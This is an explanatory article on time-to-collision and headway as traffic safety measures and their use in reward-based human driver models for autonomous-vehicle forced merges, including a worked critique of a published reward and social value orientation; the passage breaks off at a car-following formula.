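# Time-to-collision and headway in driver models for planning autonomous vehicles' interactions with human drivers

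## What do time-to-collision and headway measure?

Time-to-collision and time headway both measure, in seconds, how close a vehicle is to the one ahead of it. Traffic engineers have used them for decades to judge how dangerous a road is without waiting for crashes. More recently, some designers of autonomous vehicles have used time-to-collision to help predict what nearby human drivers will do.

A highway on-ramp shows why a vehicle would need such predictions. An autonomous car must move into the nearest highway lane before its ramp ends, and a human driver in that lane is approaching just behind the spot where the car would fit. Researchers call this a forced merge. The human may slow down or change lanes to let the car in, or may hold a steady speed and ignore it, as Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) explain in *Interaction-Aware Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Forced Merging Scenario*.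 They note in a second paper, *Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles with Interaction-Aware Behavioral Prediction* (2023), that stopping on the ramp can be dangerous when the highway is not congested.

The car's sensors can measure the position and speed of the human's vehicle, but not whether the driver intends to make room. If the planner, the software that chooses the car's path, assumes that everyone holds their speed, the car will miss gaps that a willing driver would have opened, perhaps until the ramp runs out, and if it assumes that everyone yields, the car will eventually pull out in front of someone who doesn't. The planner therefore needs a driver model, a mathematical account of how a human driver chooses actions. The model uses the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles to predict what the driver will do next.

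One common way to model a driver is to score each course the driver could take by how well it satisfies what the driver is assumed to want. The score is called a reward, and the model predicts that the driver will tend to take courses with high rewards. In the model that Li and colleagues use, a driver gains reward by keeping clear of the vehicle ahead, making progress and avoiding the effort of changing speed or lane. A modelled driver who cares only about effort stays in lane at a constant speed, whatever the car on the ramp is doing. Real drivers need not calculate rewards for the model to be useful, because it is tested by whether people behave as it predicts. Time-to-collision, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, is used in the reward for keeping clear of the vehicle ahead.

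The planner uses these predictions in receding-horizon planning. It chooses the best course for the next several seconds, the car carries out only the first part, and then the planner chooses again from the new situation. In the second paper by Li and colleagues, each plan covers six seconds, and the car follows it for half a second (15 metres at 30 m/s) before a new plan replaces it. The plan has to extend beyond that half-second because a lane change takes about four seconds, and a planner that looked only half a second ahead could start one with no room to finish it. Replanning this often also means the next plan can take into account whether the human has braked.

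### The two formulas

Suppose the autonomous car has now moved over. It has become the leading vehicle, meaning the vehicle directly ahead in the same lane, and the human behind it is the follower. The gap $d$ is the distance from the leader's rear bumper to the follower's front bumper. The closing speed is the follower's speed minus the leader's, $v_F - v_L$. Time-to-collision, or TTC, is the first divided by the second:

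$$\text{TTC} = \frac{d}{v_F - v_L} \qquad \text{if } v_F > v_L$$

This is the time until the two vehicles touch if neither changes speed or path. Time headway leaves the leader's speed out:

$$\text{time headway} = \frac{d}{v_F}$$

It is the time the follower needs, at its present speed, to reach the place where the leader's rear bumper is now.

If an autonomous car merges too slowly, at 20 m/s, with a human driver 20 metres behind at 30 m/s, the closing speed is 10 m/s. The TTC is therefore 2 seconds, and the headway is 20/30, or 0.67 seconds. If the car instead matches the traffic's speed of 30 m/s before squeezing in 9 metres ahead of the human, the closing speed is zero and the TTC is infinite, but the headway is only 0.3 seconds. The second merge therefore poses no danger by TTC, but is more dangerous than the first by headway.

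The dangers identified with the two measures also differ in real traffic. For *Comparative Analysis of Safety Performance Indicators Based on Inductive Loop Detector Data*, Mamdoohi, Fallah Zavareh and colleagues (2014) recorded a day of traffic in one lane of an Iranian freeway. Of 6,656 cases of one vehicle following another, 277 were unsafe under a 2-second headway limit and 21 under a 1.5-second TTC limit.

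A little algebra shows how the two are related:

$$\text{TTC} = \text{time headway} \times \frac{v_F}{v_F - v_L}$$

In the first merge, the follower's speed is three times the closing speed, so the TTC is three times the headway. The two are equal when the leader is stationary, as when a driver approaches a stopped queue. If the leader is moving forward, TTC is longer than headway, and the difference grows without limit as the two vehicles' speeds converge. The two measures therefore differ most in steady highway following, when everyone is driving at nearly the same speed.

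"Headway" has two meanings, and authors do not always say which they intend. Green (2007), in *Why Driving Performance Measures Are Sometimes Not Accurate*, traces the confusion to two professions. Highway engineers measure the time between one vehicle's front bumper passing a fixed point and the next vehicle's front bumper passing it, because that interval gives the number of vehicles a lane can carry in an hour. Researchers who study drivers measure from the leader's rear bumper instead, because that gives the time the follower has to react. This second interval is strictly called the "time gap". The two measures differ by the time the follower takes to cover the leader's length. In Green's example, a driver at 96 km/h with a 1.0-second gap behind a 4.7-metre car has a front-to-front headway of about 1.17 seconds. With the same speed and gap behind an 18.3-metre tractor-trailer, the headway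 would be nearly 1.7 seconds.

The choice matters more at short range. If the autonomous car were 4.7 metres long and we measured from its front bumper, the 0.3 seconds in the second merge would become 0.46, making a very tight gap look about 50% larger. The bumper-to-bumper meaning is the right one for a driver model, and "time headway" has that meaning from here on.

Green also asks when a vehicle merging from the next lane becomes the leading vehicle. It could be when any part of it crosses the line, when more than half of it has crossed, or when all of it has. Until then, the human driver's TTC refers to a vehicle farther ahead, or to none. Two researchers using different definitions could therefore report different TTCs for the first second or two of the same recorded merge.

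### When time-to-collision is infinite or undefined

The TTC formula applies only when the follower is faster than the leader, which excludes much of ordinary driving. At equal speeds, the formula divides by zero. Calling the result infinite is reasonable because TTC grows without bound as the closing speed shrinks. With a 9-metre gap, for example, TTC is 9 seconds at a closing speed of 1 m/s and 90 seconds at 0.1 m/s. However, a tiny error in a measured speed can then turn an infinite TTC into a finite one, or the reverse.

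If the leader is faster than the follower, the gap is growing and the formula gives a negative number, which can't be the time until a future event. In *Comparative assessment of safety indicators for vehicle trajectories on highways*, Mullakkal-Babu, Wang and colleagues (2017) therefore treat TTC as undefined in this case. Time headway is defined whenever the follower is moving and there is a vehicle ahead, even if that vehicle is faster.

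One workaround for researchers who need a TTC value at every instant is to exclude pairs of vehicles that are closing very slowly or not at all. *hia-gat* (2026), a paper on predicting conflicts between vehicles on freeways, computes TTC only for pairs closing at more than half a foot per second, about 0.15 m/s. For a 9-metre gap, this rule discards TTCs longer than about a minute, which matter little.

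Another option is to use inverse TTC, the closing speed divided by the gap, so a higher value means more danger. It is 0.5 per second in the first merge and zero in the second. *Reinterpreting Safety Thresholds as Neuron Spiking Thresholds* (2026) sets it to zero whenever two vehicles are not on a collision course, including when the gap is widening. But inverse TTC instead grows without bound as the gap approaches zero, which Mullakkal-Babu and colleagues note is awkward for adaptive cruise control software.

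Li and colleagues use a third method, capping TTC at a maximum before rescaling it. All three methods remove the infinite value, but at equal speeds they still give a gap of 9 metres the same value as a gap of 90 metres.

### From near misses to a measure of safety

TTC began as a way to study near-crashes. Crashes themselves make poor data on road safety. The 2018 review *In search of surrogate safety indicators for vulnerable road users* explains that they are rare and partly random, so a single site may need years of records, and that many are never reported. Engineers therefore turned to surrogate safety measures, which are quantities they can compute from ordinary traffic and use as a proxy for crash risk. The assumption is that close calls and crashes belong on one scale of severity, and that close calls are far more common and so far easier to count.

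Early methods of spotting traffic conflicts relied on the judgement of trained observers at the roadside. In *Near-miss determination through use of a scale of danger*, Hayward (1972) proposed an objective measurement instead: the time left until the two vehicles would collide, or time-to-collision (TTC). *Two-dimensional time-to-collision measures for articulated vehicles* (2025) still counts TTC among the most widely used surrogate measures in collision avoidance systems, and describes it as designed mainly for rear-end crashes.

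TTC changes from moment to moment, so comparing encounters means choosing a single value for each. The usual choices are the lowest TTC and the TTC when somebody first brakes or swerves. In the first merge, the TTC starts at 2 seconds, and it never falls below that if the human immediately brakes at 5 m/s². A human who takes a second to react and then brakes hard, at 8 m/s², has a lowest TTC of 0.97 seconds and ends up less than 4 metres from the car's bumper.

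The lowest value belongs to a single instant, however, and says nothing about how long the danger lasted. Minderhoud and Bovy proposed two measures in 2001 that do, both of which *In search of surrogate safety indicators for vulnerable road users* describes. Each begins with a threshold below which TTC counts as dangerous. Time-exposed TTC is the total time that the vehicle spends below the threshold. Time-integrated TTC also takes account of how far below it the vehicle goes, by measuring the area between the threshold $\tau^*$ and the TTC curve:

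$$\text{time-integrated TTC} = \int \max\bigl(0,\ \tau^* - \text{TTC}(t)\bigr)\,dt$$

The slow-reacting human in the first merge has a TTC below the 1.5-second threshold for about 1.4 seconds, and the area is about 0.52 seconds squared. The human who braked at once scores zero on both measures. Another driver might have the same lowest TTC as the slow-reacting human, 0.97 seconds, but recover almost immediately. Minderhoud and Bovy's measures would both be lower for that driver.

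Engineers have mostly calculated measures like these after the event, to rank sites or compare road designs. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (Salah, Li and Wang, 2026) describes a smaller but growing body of work that uses surrogate measures in real time, for instance to limit the paths a vehicle may plan. Post-encroachment time, the interval between one road user leaving a spot and the next arriving there, can't be measured until the second has arrived, which is too late for a warning. TTC needs only current positions and speeds, so a computer can calculate it during an encounter. A planner can also calculate TTC from predicted positions and speeds, which is necessary for a driver model that scores possible futures.

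## How does time-to-collision become a reward in a driver model?

A model that scores a driver's possible futures has to add up different kinds of quantities, such as seconds of time-to-collision, metres of progress and the effort of braking. Li and colleagues convert each quantity to a number between 0 and 1, where 1 is best, and weight it by how much the driver cares about it. They set out this reward in September 2023, in the first of their two papers on forced merging, and revised parts of it in the second paper that October.

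### From seconds to a score

Li and colleagues call the part of the reward that uses TTC "safety consciousness", written $h$. They first clip the TTC with the leading vehicle: any value below 0.2 seconds becomes 0.2, and any value above 3 seconds becomes 3. Then they rescale what is left to run from 0 to 1:

$$h = \frac{\text{TTC clipped to } [0.2,\ 3] - 0.2}{2.8}$$

If the autonomous car merges too slowly in front of a human driver and leaves the human a TTC of 2 seconds, $h$ is 1.8/2.8, or 0.64. If neither changes speed, half a second later the TTC is 1.5 seconds and $h$ has dropped to 0.46. If the car had matched the human's speed, the TTC would have been infinite, clipping would have reduced it to 3 seconds, and $h$ would have been 1.

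There is little difference in practice between TTC values below the lower limit. For example, at a TTC of 0.2 seconds and a closing speed of 10 m/s, the human could avoid a collision only by braking at 25 m/s², but the model caps all braking at 6 m/s².

The upper limit of 3 seconds is odder, because Li and colleagues describe it as a headway but apply it to TTC. At 30 m/s, a headway of 3 seconds is a gap of 90 metres. A TTC of 3 seconds is a gap of 30 metres if the follower is closing at 10 m/s, and only 6 metres at 2 m/s, so a modelled driver can earn the full score for safety consciousness while 6 metres from the vehicle ahead at highway speed. Li and colleagues make a similar mix-up in the October paper, where they describe a driver who cares only about $h$ as one who tries to "maximize the headway distance". A longer gap raises $h$ only while the driver is closing in and the TTC is between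 the two limits. The difference matters most in close following at equal speed, where a longer gap does not raise $h$.

The score is also linear in TTC, so a driver loses 0.36 whether TTC falls from 3 seconds to 2 or from 1.2 seconds to 0.2. But the second drop is far more dangerous. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the first raises the braking needed to avoid contact from 1.7 to 2.5 m/s², while the second raises it from 4.2 to 25 m/s², which is harder than a car can brake.

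Other rewards are nonlinear in TTC. *Z-Merge* (2025), a method for training vehicles to merge, applies no TTC penalty above 1.2 seconds. At or below that threshold, the penalty is $e^{-\text{TTC}}$, so it jumps to 0.30 and rises to 0.82 at 0.2 seconds. *Autonomous Vehicle Decision-Making Framework for Considering Malicious Behavior at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) raises the weight on safety from 1/3 in ordinary driving to 1 once the TTC falls to a critical value. Both rewards were designed for the autonomous vehicle, not as models of human drivers. But either would fit a human who ignores the vehicle ahead until the situation becomes urgent better than a linear penalty would.

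Headway is defined more often than TTC and is easier to compute. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, nevertheless prefer TTC as a risk term because a small TTC is distinctive of situations that demand an immediate response, while a small headway may not be critical. This is a reason to use TTC to measure danger, but it doesn't establish that people actually steer and brake by TTC, which a driver model depends on.

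In September, Li and colleagues scored $h$ at every time step, but in October they split each possible trajectory into segments and scored $h$ only at the end of each one. This makes little difference with the half-second segments they used in their tests. At constant speeds, TTC falls by half a second over each segment, so the score at the end differs from the score at the start by at most 0.18. They check for collisions over the whole segment, so a brief contact in the middle still counts.

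### The driver's own reward

Safety consciousness is one of three terms that a modelled driver can value. The second is progress, $\tau$, which is higher the closer the vehicle is to its destination at the end of the segment. The third, $e$, goes by the name "control effort" but works the other way round: it is high when the driver stays in lane at a constant speed, and lower when the driver changes lane, accelerates or brakes. Each driver has three weights, $w$, which add up to 1 in the tests by Li and colleagues. There is also a collision indicator, $c$, which is 1 if the two vehicles touch during the segment and 0 if they don't. Together they give the personal reward:

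$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } c = 1 \\ w_1 h + w_2 \tau + w_3 e & \text{if } c = 0 \end{cases}$$

Suppose the human with a TTC of 2 seconds has a progress of 0.5 and is holding a steady speed, so $e$ is 1. With equal weights, the reward is (0.64 + 0.5 + 1)/3, or 0.71. In the same situation, a driver with all the weight on effort gets a reward of 1, and one with all the weight on safety consciousness gets 0.64. The model uses these differences in weights to explain why two people in the same situation act differently. Estimating the weights of a driver the vehicle hasn't met before is a separate problem.

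The treatment of collisions is newer than the rest. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Driver and Vehicle Interactions for Verification and Validation* (Li, Oyler and colleagues, 2016) describes an earlier driver model from the same Michigan department with almost the same terms: collision, speed, headway and effort. But that model adds all the terms together, and the penalty for entering another vehicle's safety zone has a far larger weight than the others. The designers counted headway as comfort. Their $h$ was a headway distance, scored −1 for "close", 0 for "nominal" and 1 for "far", on the grounds that a human driver can hardly measure exact distances.

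Liu, Li and colleagues still treated spacing as a matter of comfort in *Interaction-Aware Trajectory Prediction and Planning for Autonomous Vehicles in Forced Merge Scenarios* (2021). To keep the autonomous car from colliding, they used a hard constraint, which removes unsafe options before any scoring begins. They criticised learned driving policies for promoting safety only through terms in a reward. The 2023 driver model replaced distance with TTC, and a collision now cancels the reward for the segment where it happens instead of incurring a large penalty.

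### Caring about other drivers

None of the drivers modelled so far would slow down just to let someone in. To model this behaviour, Li and colleagues use social value orientation, a psychological measure of how people weigh their own gains against other people's.

Psychologists usually measure social value orientation with choices about money or points. The items excerpted in *Wherefore art thou competitors?* come from a common test called the Triple Dominance Measure, which has nine choices with three options each. In one, a person can take 480 and give the other player 480, take 540 and give 280, or take 480 and give 80. The last option gives the other player 400 less than the first and gains the chooser nothing, so it appeals only to someone who wants to be as far ahead as possible, which is how psychologists define a competitive orientation. The test assigns people to a category if at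 least six of their nine choices fit it.

Li and colleagues turn these categories into pairs of coefficients. A driver's full reward, $R$, is

$$R = \alpha \, r_{\text{own}} + \beta \, r_{\text{others}}$$

where $r_{\text{others}}$ is the average reward of the adjacent drivers. Applying the same coefficients to the three money options shows that they behave as the psychology requires. The highest score in each row is in bold.

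| Orientation | $\alpha$ (own) | $\beta$ (others) | 480 / 480 | 540 / 280 | 480 / 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 0 | 1 | **480** | 280 | 80 |
| Prosocial | 1/2 | 1/2 | **480** | 410 | 280 |
| Egoistic | 1 | 0 | 480 | **540** | 480 |
| Competitive | 1/2 | −1/2 | 0 | 130 | **200** |

A driver's decision can depend on whether they are egoistic or prosocial. Suppose a driver's own reward depends only on effort, and is 1 for holding speed and 0.5 for slowing down. Slowing down would raise the merging car's reward from 0.3 to 0.9. An egoistic driver counts only their own reward and holds speed. A prosocial driver averages the two cars' rewards, which gives (1 + 0.3)/2 = 0.65 for holding speed and (0.5 + 0.9)/2 = 0.70 for slowing down, so they slow down.

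To calculate this sum, the modelled driver has to guess what the other drivers want. Li and colleagues assume that every driver expects its neighbours to give equal weight to safety consciousness, progress and effort. An altruistic driver's own weights then have no effect, because that driver ignores its own reward.

The four categories are a coarse version of a continuous scale. *RACE-SM* (2024), which uses social value orientation to train a merging vehicle, traces the scale to a ring proposed by Griesinger and colleagues, on which a person's orientation is an angle. The usual formula, given in *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation* (2022), adds the person's own reward times the cosine of the angle to the other's reward times its sine. An egoist is at 0° and an altruist at 90°. Li and colleagues' prosocial driver would be at 45° and their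 competitive driver at −45°.

More recent work keeps the angle continuous and lets it change over time. *SocialTraj* (2025) infers it from a vehicle's recent path. In one merge, the inferred angle rose to about 135° for a vehicle that stayed slow to make room, and later fell towards 22.5° as the driver's own interests took over again. On Griesinger's ring, an angle past 90° gives a person's own reward a negative weight, so taken literally, this driver briefly wanted a lower reward for themselves. It seems more likely that the angle reflected the manoeuvre than the driver's character.

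Zhao, Sun and Wang (2023), in *Measuring Sociality in Driving Interaction*, similarly found that drivers' preferences at intersections followed different patterns for turning left and going straight. Some drivers seemed to act competitively to coordinate, for instance by keeping up their speed to make clear who would go first.

Competitive people appear to be rare. *Future of nature, our future* asked participants to imagine dividing money with a stranger, and classified none of 150 Poles and 2 of 151 Swedes as competitive. It classified 77% of the Poles and 83% of the Swedes as prosocial. These results may not carry over to driving, since people in a hurry may be less generous than people filling in a questionnaire. Still, 7 of the 22 combinations of orientation and weights that Li and colleagues use represent competitive drivers, and their planner initially treats all 22 as equally likely.

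### From rewards to predictions

Each reward is for one segment of a trajectory, so Li and colleagues compare whole trajectories by adding up the rewards over the next six seconds. They multiply the reward for each later segment by a further discount factor between 0 and 1, so that the near future counts for more. They call the total $Q$.

The total also depends on what the neighbours do, so $Q$ averages it over all the trajectories they could take. The modelled driver doesn't try to predict which ones they will take. If a segment would lead to contact in a tenth of those trajectories, it loses roughly a tenth of its reward.

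In the simplest version of the model, the driver picks the trajectory with the highest $Q$. Real people are less consistent, so for prediction Li and colleagues use the softmax rule, which gives every available trajectory $\gamma$ some probability:

$$P(\gamma) = \frac{e^{Q(\gamma)}}{\sum_{\gamma'} e^{Q(\gamma')}}$$

How likely one trajectory is relative to another depends only on the difference between their $Q$ scores, so adding the same amount to every score changes nothing. A trajectory that scores 0.1 more than another is about 1.1 times as likely, one that scores 1 more is about 2.7 times as likely, and one that scores 5 more is about 148 times as likely. Multiplying every score by the same number greater than 1 widens these differences and makes the modelled driver more predictable.

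The model chooses from up to 225 trajectories at any moment. Before applying the softmax rule, Li and colleagues delete those that cross the edge of the road, which therefore have a probability of exactly zero. Trajectories that hit another vehicle stay in the list, and the softmax rule assigns them probabilities based on their scores.

### Putting the reward to the test

The calculations below show what kind of driver the formulas describe by applying them, as printed, to simple cases. These calculations are not from the papers by Li and colleagues.

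With equal weights, a gain of 0.3 in progress makes up for a loss of 0.3 in $h$, which is 0.84 seconds of TTC. So a driver with a TTC of 2 seconds would accept a drop to 1.16 seconds for that gain. People do give up some safety to get somewhere sooner, so a model can reasonably allow this. But the size of the trade-off comes from the choice of 0.2 and 3 seconds as the limits. With an upper limit of 5 seconds, the same gain in progress would make up for a loss of 1.44 seconds.

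The reward's treatment of collisions is harder to defend. For an egoistic, prosocial or altruistic driver, contact scores zero, the lowest score a segment can get, but only in the segments in which the vehicles touch.

In the earlier example, the human is driving at 30 m/s, 20 metres behind a car that has merged at 20 m/s and will hold that speed. The human could brake at 5 m/s² for two seconds, ending up 10 metres behind the car at the same speed, or could keep going at 30 m/s. The formula doesn't end a trajectory when two vehicles touch, and the equations of motion don't account for contact, so in the model the human who keeps going drives through the car and out the other side. If both vehicles are 4.7 metres long, they overlap from 2.0 to 2.9 seconds. This affects two of the twelve half-second segments, and the other ten count as ordinary driving.

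Suppose that $e$ is 0.5 while braking and 1 otherwise, progress stays at 0.5, the road beyond the car is clear, and there is no discounting. An egoistic driver with equal weights scores 9.2 for braking and 7.3 for crashing. The softmax rule turns this difference of 1.9 into odds of only 6.5 to 1 in favor of braking, so if these were the only two options, the model would predict a crash 13% of the time. A discount factor would raise that figure, because most of the penalty for crashing comes later than the penalty for braking.

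An egoistic driver who cares only about effort does worse. Braking loses half a point in each of four segments, and crashing loses one point in each of two, so both options score 10. Any discounting then makes the crash score higher. These weights are one of the seven sets that Li and colleagues use.

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, found the same kind of fault in other researchers' rewards for autonomous vehicles. They proposed eight "sanity checks", simple tests that a reward should pass before anyone trains a vehicle on it. One check compares driving well until a crash halfway to the destination with never leaving the parking space. Anybody would prefer to stay parked, but seven of the nine published rewards for which Knox and colleagues could make the calculation scored the crash higher.

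The mechanism can be much the same as in the merge. Abouelazm and colleagues describe a vehicle that drives into an obstacle rather than wait, because the small penalties for waiting add up to more than the single penalty for crashing. In the merge, the small penalties are for braking.

In another check, Knox and colleagues calculated how often a vehicle could crash before it would score higher by not driving at all. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, driving would still score higher for a vehicle that crashed about 2,000 times as often as they estimate a drunk American aged 16 or 17 does. One of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply.

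A similar calculation applies to a single segment of the merge. If braking is worth 0.6, and holding speed is worth 0.8 without contact and 0 with it, an egoistic driver is indifferent when the chance of contact is 25% and holds speed when it is lower. The modelled driver would therefore hold speed at a 20% chance of a collision, a risk an ordinary motorist would not take to avoid braking.

Knox and colleagues also warn against rewarding behaviour that usually leads to a good outcome instead of rewarding the outcome itself. Of the 19 papers they reviewed, 13 did this, and one of their examples is a reward for keeping farther from other vehicles. Safety consciousness is also such a reward, because drivers presumably want to avoid collisions and a long TTC is a means to that. Rewarding the means could cause serious harm in a vehicle that optimises its reward relentlessly, but it may be harmless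 or even accurate in a model of a person, since people do drive by habits and rules of thumb.

### When contact pays

A competitive driver's reward is half the difference between its individual reward and the others', so it is negative whenever the others are doing better. Contact sets both individual rewards to zero, so a competitive driver who is doing worse than the others gets a higher reward from contact than from staying behind. No choice of weights can remove this problem.

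A competitive driver who cares only about safety consciousness and has a TTC of 1.32 seconds gets a personal reward of 0.4. The driver ahead has a clear road, a steady speed and a progress score of 0.4, which average out to a reward of 0.8. The competitive driver's score is therefore (0.4 − 0.8)/2, or −0.2. If the two vehicles touched, the score would be 0, so a driver who wants only a long TTC scores higher by hitting the vehicle ahead than by staying where they are.

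This driver can do better by dropping back until $h$ is 1, which scores +0.1, but a competitive driver who cares only about effort has no better option. In the merge with the slow car, if the car's reward is 0.8 whenever the vehicles aren't touching, braking scores 0.2 over the six seconds and driving through the car scores 1.0.

The obvious repair is to bring back the large collision penalty from the 2016 model. On its own that would fail. If each driver's personal reward includes a penalty $K$ for a collision, the competitive driver's score becomes

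$$\tfrac{1}{2}(r_{\text{own}} - K) - \tfrac{1}{2}(r_{\text{others}} - K) = \tfrac{1}{2}(r_{\text{own}} - r_{\text{others}})$$

and the penalty cancels, however large it is. The driver suffers from the crash and enjoys the other's suffering in equal measure.

Zhao and colleagues identified the underlying difficulty with social value orientation before Li and colleagues published their model. It requires the modeller to classify every reward as either the driver's own or other people's, but avoiding a collision benefits both drivers and so fits neither category. Zhao and colleagues instead split rewards into individual ones, such as travelling quickly, and group ones, such as keeping vehicles apart. A cooperative driver puts a positive weight on the group reward.

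Their version has the same problem. A competitive driver in their model has a negative weight on the group reward, which grows with the smallest distance between the two vehicles, so other things being equal, that driver prefers to pass closer. A collision penalty outside the social weighting would work in either model, because every driver would bear it in full regardless of their attitude to the others. Deleting trajectories that are certain to end in contact, as Li and colleagues already do for the edge of the road, would have much the same effect.

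### Does a description of drivers need to pass these tests?

A good reply to much of this is that Knox and colleagues wrote their checks for rewards that a vehicle will pursue, where a mistake in the reward leads to mistakes in driving. The reward in a driver model is meant to describe what people are likely to do, and people tailgate, misjudge gaps and occasionally crash. The autonomous car uses a different reward to plan the merge. On this view, the driver's reward only needs to score likely actions above unlikely ones, even if nobody would endorse it.

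A driver model could pass every check for good driving and still be poor at predicting what people on the highway will do. Researchers who build models of human drivers judge them by how closely they match human behavior. In *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025), one variant of the model anticipated collisions earlier, reacted faster and resolved the conflict safely. The paper treats this as a defect because in many situations the variant overreacted in a way that humans don't.

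The reply applies to trading progress for TTC and to using a rule of thumb in place of the outcome that drivers care about, since both are claims about people that data could support or refute. It also applies to ordinary traffic in general. When none of a driver's plausible trajectories leads to contact, the collision indicator is zero for all of them, so how it enters the formula doesn't affect the prediction.

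It doesn't cover the crash in the slow merge. A model that rates driving through another car as equal to braking fails by the descriptive standard too, because people brake every day and hardly ever choose to hit another car. Human crashes are mostly errors of attention or judgement, but this modelled driver has seen the car and weighed hitting it against the inconvenience of slowing down.

The planner uses the probabilities from the softmax rule, which depend on the size of the differences between rewards as well as their order. Multiplying every reward by 10 would leave the equal-weights driver's ranking unchanged but reduce the predicted chance of a crash from 13% to less than one in 100 million. The formula as printed has no adjustable number for setting the scale of the rewards, so the scale is a by-product of running every term from 0 to 1 and scoring two segments a second.

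Knox and colleagues apply their checks to rewards that people write by hand, but also recommend them as a partial test for rewards that a computer learns from human behaviour. They point out that learning methods have traditionally adjusted only the weights on terms a designer has already chosen, and the driver model is learned this way. Observing a driver for longer can improve the estimate of how much they care about TTC, progress and effort, but it can't add the missing aversion to a crash. The error is largest when contact is a few seconds away, which happens more often in forced merges than in most highway driving.

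## Do people drive by time-to-collision, by headway or by something else?

Estimating how much a driver cares about TTC is worthwhile only if TTC affects how people drive. Drivers have no instruments for measuring gaps or closing speeds, so they would have to judge TTC by eye.

### What a driver can see

The psychologist David Lee described such a way in 1976, in what Fleming, Allison and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive driver modelling in ADAS to improve user acceptance*, call perhaps the most widely cited work on driver perception in car following. As a driver closes in on a car, the car's image in the driver's eye expands. Researchers call this looming. A car of width $W$ at distance $d$ fills an angle $\varphi$ of about $W/d$ radians. If the closing speed is $\Delta v$, the angle grows at a rate $\dot\varphi$ of about $W\Delta v/d^2$. Dividing the angle by its growth rate gives TTC:

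$$\frac{\varphi}{\dot\varphi} = \frac{W/d}{W\Delta v/d^2} = \frac{d}{\Delta v} = \text{TTC}$$

The width cancels out, and the driver doesn't need to know the distance or the speed. In the slow merge, a car 1.8 metres wide and 20 metres ahead fills 0.09 radians, or about 5 degrees, of the driver's view, and this angle grows by 0.045 radians per second. Dividing the angle by its growth rate gives 2 seconds. A truck twice as wide, twice as far away and closing twice as fast would look the same and would also be 2 seconds away. Lee suggested that drivers use this ratio to notice that they are on a collision course, decide when to brake and adjust their braking.

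Looming does not help drivers judge headway. In steady following, the lead vehicle's image stays the same size, so drivers have to judge the gap and their own speed in other ways.

People can't see very slow expansion, however. If $\dot\varphi_0$ is the slowest rate they can detect, the longest TTC they can perceive is

$$\text{TTC}_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{W}{\Delta v\,\dot\varphi_0}}$$

Eclipse's *Tau Theory*, a documentation page for a driver model called the Stochastic Cognitive Model, gives a formula for when a driver can see the car ahead expanding. With a threshold of 0.003 radians per second, a driver closing at 10 m/s on a car 1.8 metres wide could see it expanding 7.7 seconds before collision. A driver approaching a stopped car of the same width at 30 m/s would have only 4.5 seconds. Lee (1972), in *Theory of visual information available for vehicle control*, concluded that a higher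 threshold, a faster closing speed and harder braking by the leader all raise the danger of hitting it. Lee suggested a signal to warn drivers when they need to brake.

The Stochastic Cognitive Model treats any TTC above this limit as infinite. Li and colleagues' cap of 3 seconds has a similar effect, but the limits of eyesight don't justify it, because with the same threshold a driver could perceive a TTC of 3 seconds at any closing speed up to 67 m/s (240 km/h).

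People can see TTC, but they consistently underestimate it, according to van der Horst in *Time-to-collision as a cue for decision-making in braking*. Van der Horst also ran a field experiment in which drivers approached a stationary object and braked at the last moment they thought would let them stop. The results supported the idea that drivers use TTC both to decide when to start braking and to control their braking. But TTC and headway are equal when the object ahead is stationary, so this experiment alone can't show which one the drivers were using.

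### Headway for following, time-to-collision for braking

Time-to-collision and headway differ when the vehicle ahead is moving. In a driving simulator study that Van Winsum and Heino published in 1996, each driver kept about the same headway at different speeds. Headways ranged from 0.67 to 1.52 seconds across drivers, according to Fleming and colleagues.

TTC became important when the leader slowed down. Drivers began to brake at a TTC of between 3 and 6 seconds, whether the leader slowed from 60 to 40 km/h or from 50 to 30, as Ramezani-Khansari, Moghadas Nejad and Moogehi (2021) report in *Comparing time to collision and time headway as safety criteria*. The lowest TTC during braking ranged from 2.5 to 5.1 seconds. Van Winsum and Heino concluded that TTC influenced when drivers braked and how they controlled their braking. Drivers who followed closely were better than others at braking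 as hard as the situation required, though no better at perceiving TTC.

A simulator study of 18 drivers, *Prefered time headway in car-following and individual differences in perceptual-motor skills*, found that TTC strongly affected the braking of drivers who preferred short headways but hardly affected that of drivers who preferred long ones. A model could represent this by giving the two groups different weights on TTC. But the drivers who preferred long headways may have cared just as much about safety and left enough room that they seldom needed to respond to TTC.

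Most of these braking TTCs are above 3 seconds, where Li and colleagues' safety-consciousness score, $h$, is at its maximum of 1. Their modelled driver looks six seconds ahead, so it can brake early to prevent a lower TTC later. But a driver who never lets TTC fall below 5 seconds gets the same score as one who lets it fall to 3.1.

The score also doesn't depend on headway in steady following, so a modelled driver who values progress has no reason to keep a longer gap. Suppose the driver starts 30 metres behind the leader and slows just enough to hold TTC at 3 seconds. The gap shrinks to 11 metres after three seconds and 4 metres after six, and $h$ remains 1 throughout. Van Winsum and Heino's drivers didn't close in on the leader like this.

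Ramezani-Khansari and colleagues argue that headway is the main criterion even for braking. They had 118 people drive in a simulator and recorded each driver's headway at the point where braking stopped the gap from closing. It averaged 1.1 seconds, and they concluded that drivers try to keep that value. But the headways they recorded don't fit a constant very well. They averaged 0.7 seconds when TTC was below 4 seconds and 1.6 seconds when TTC was above 16 seconds, and individual values varied widely.

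They also found that the correlation between TTC and this headway was 0.62 at TTCs below 4 seconds and disappeared above 16 seconds. Some correlation is inevitable, because a short gap makes both measures smaller. The result does suggest that drivers pay little attention to TTC when it is long, but this is unsurprising, because a TTC of 16 seconds doesn't call for urgent braking.

### How car-following models use both

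Traffic engineers have built simple models of car following since at least the 1940s, and two early ones each included half of what Van Winsum and Heino found. Fleming and colleagues describe a 1953 model by Pipes in which the driver keeps a fixed minimum distance plus a distance proportional to speed, which amounts to a constant headway at higher speeds. In a 1958 model by Chandler and colleagues, the driver waits a reaction time, then accelerates in proportion to the difference in speed from the car ahead. This driver has no preferred gap and will follow at 5 metres as readily as at 50.

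The Intelligent Driver Model, which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing published in 2000, combines the two. It first calculates a desired gap $d^*$:

$$d^* = d_0 + v_F T + \frac{v_F\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

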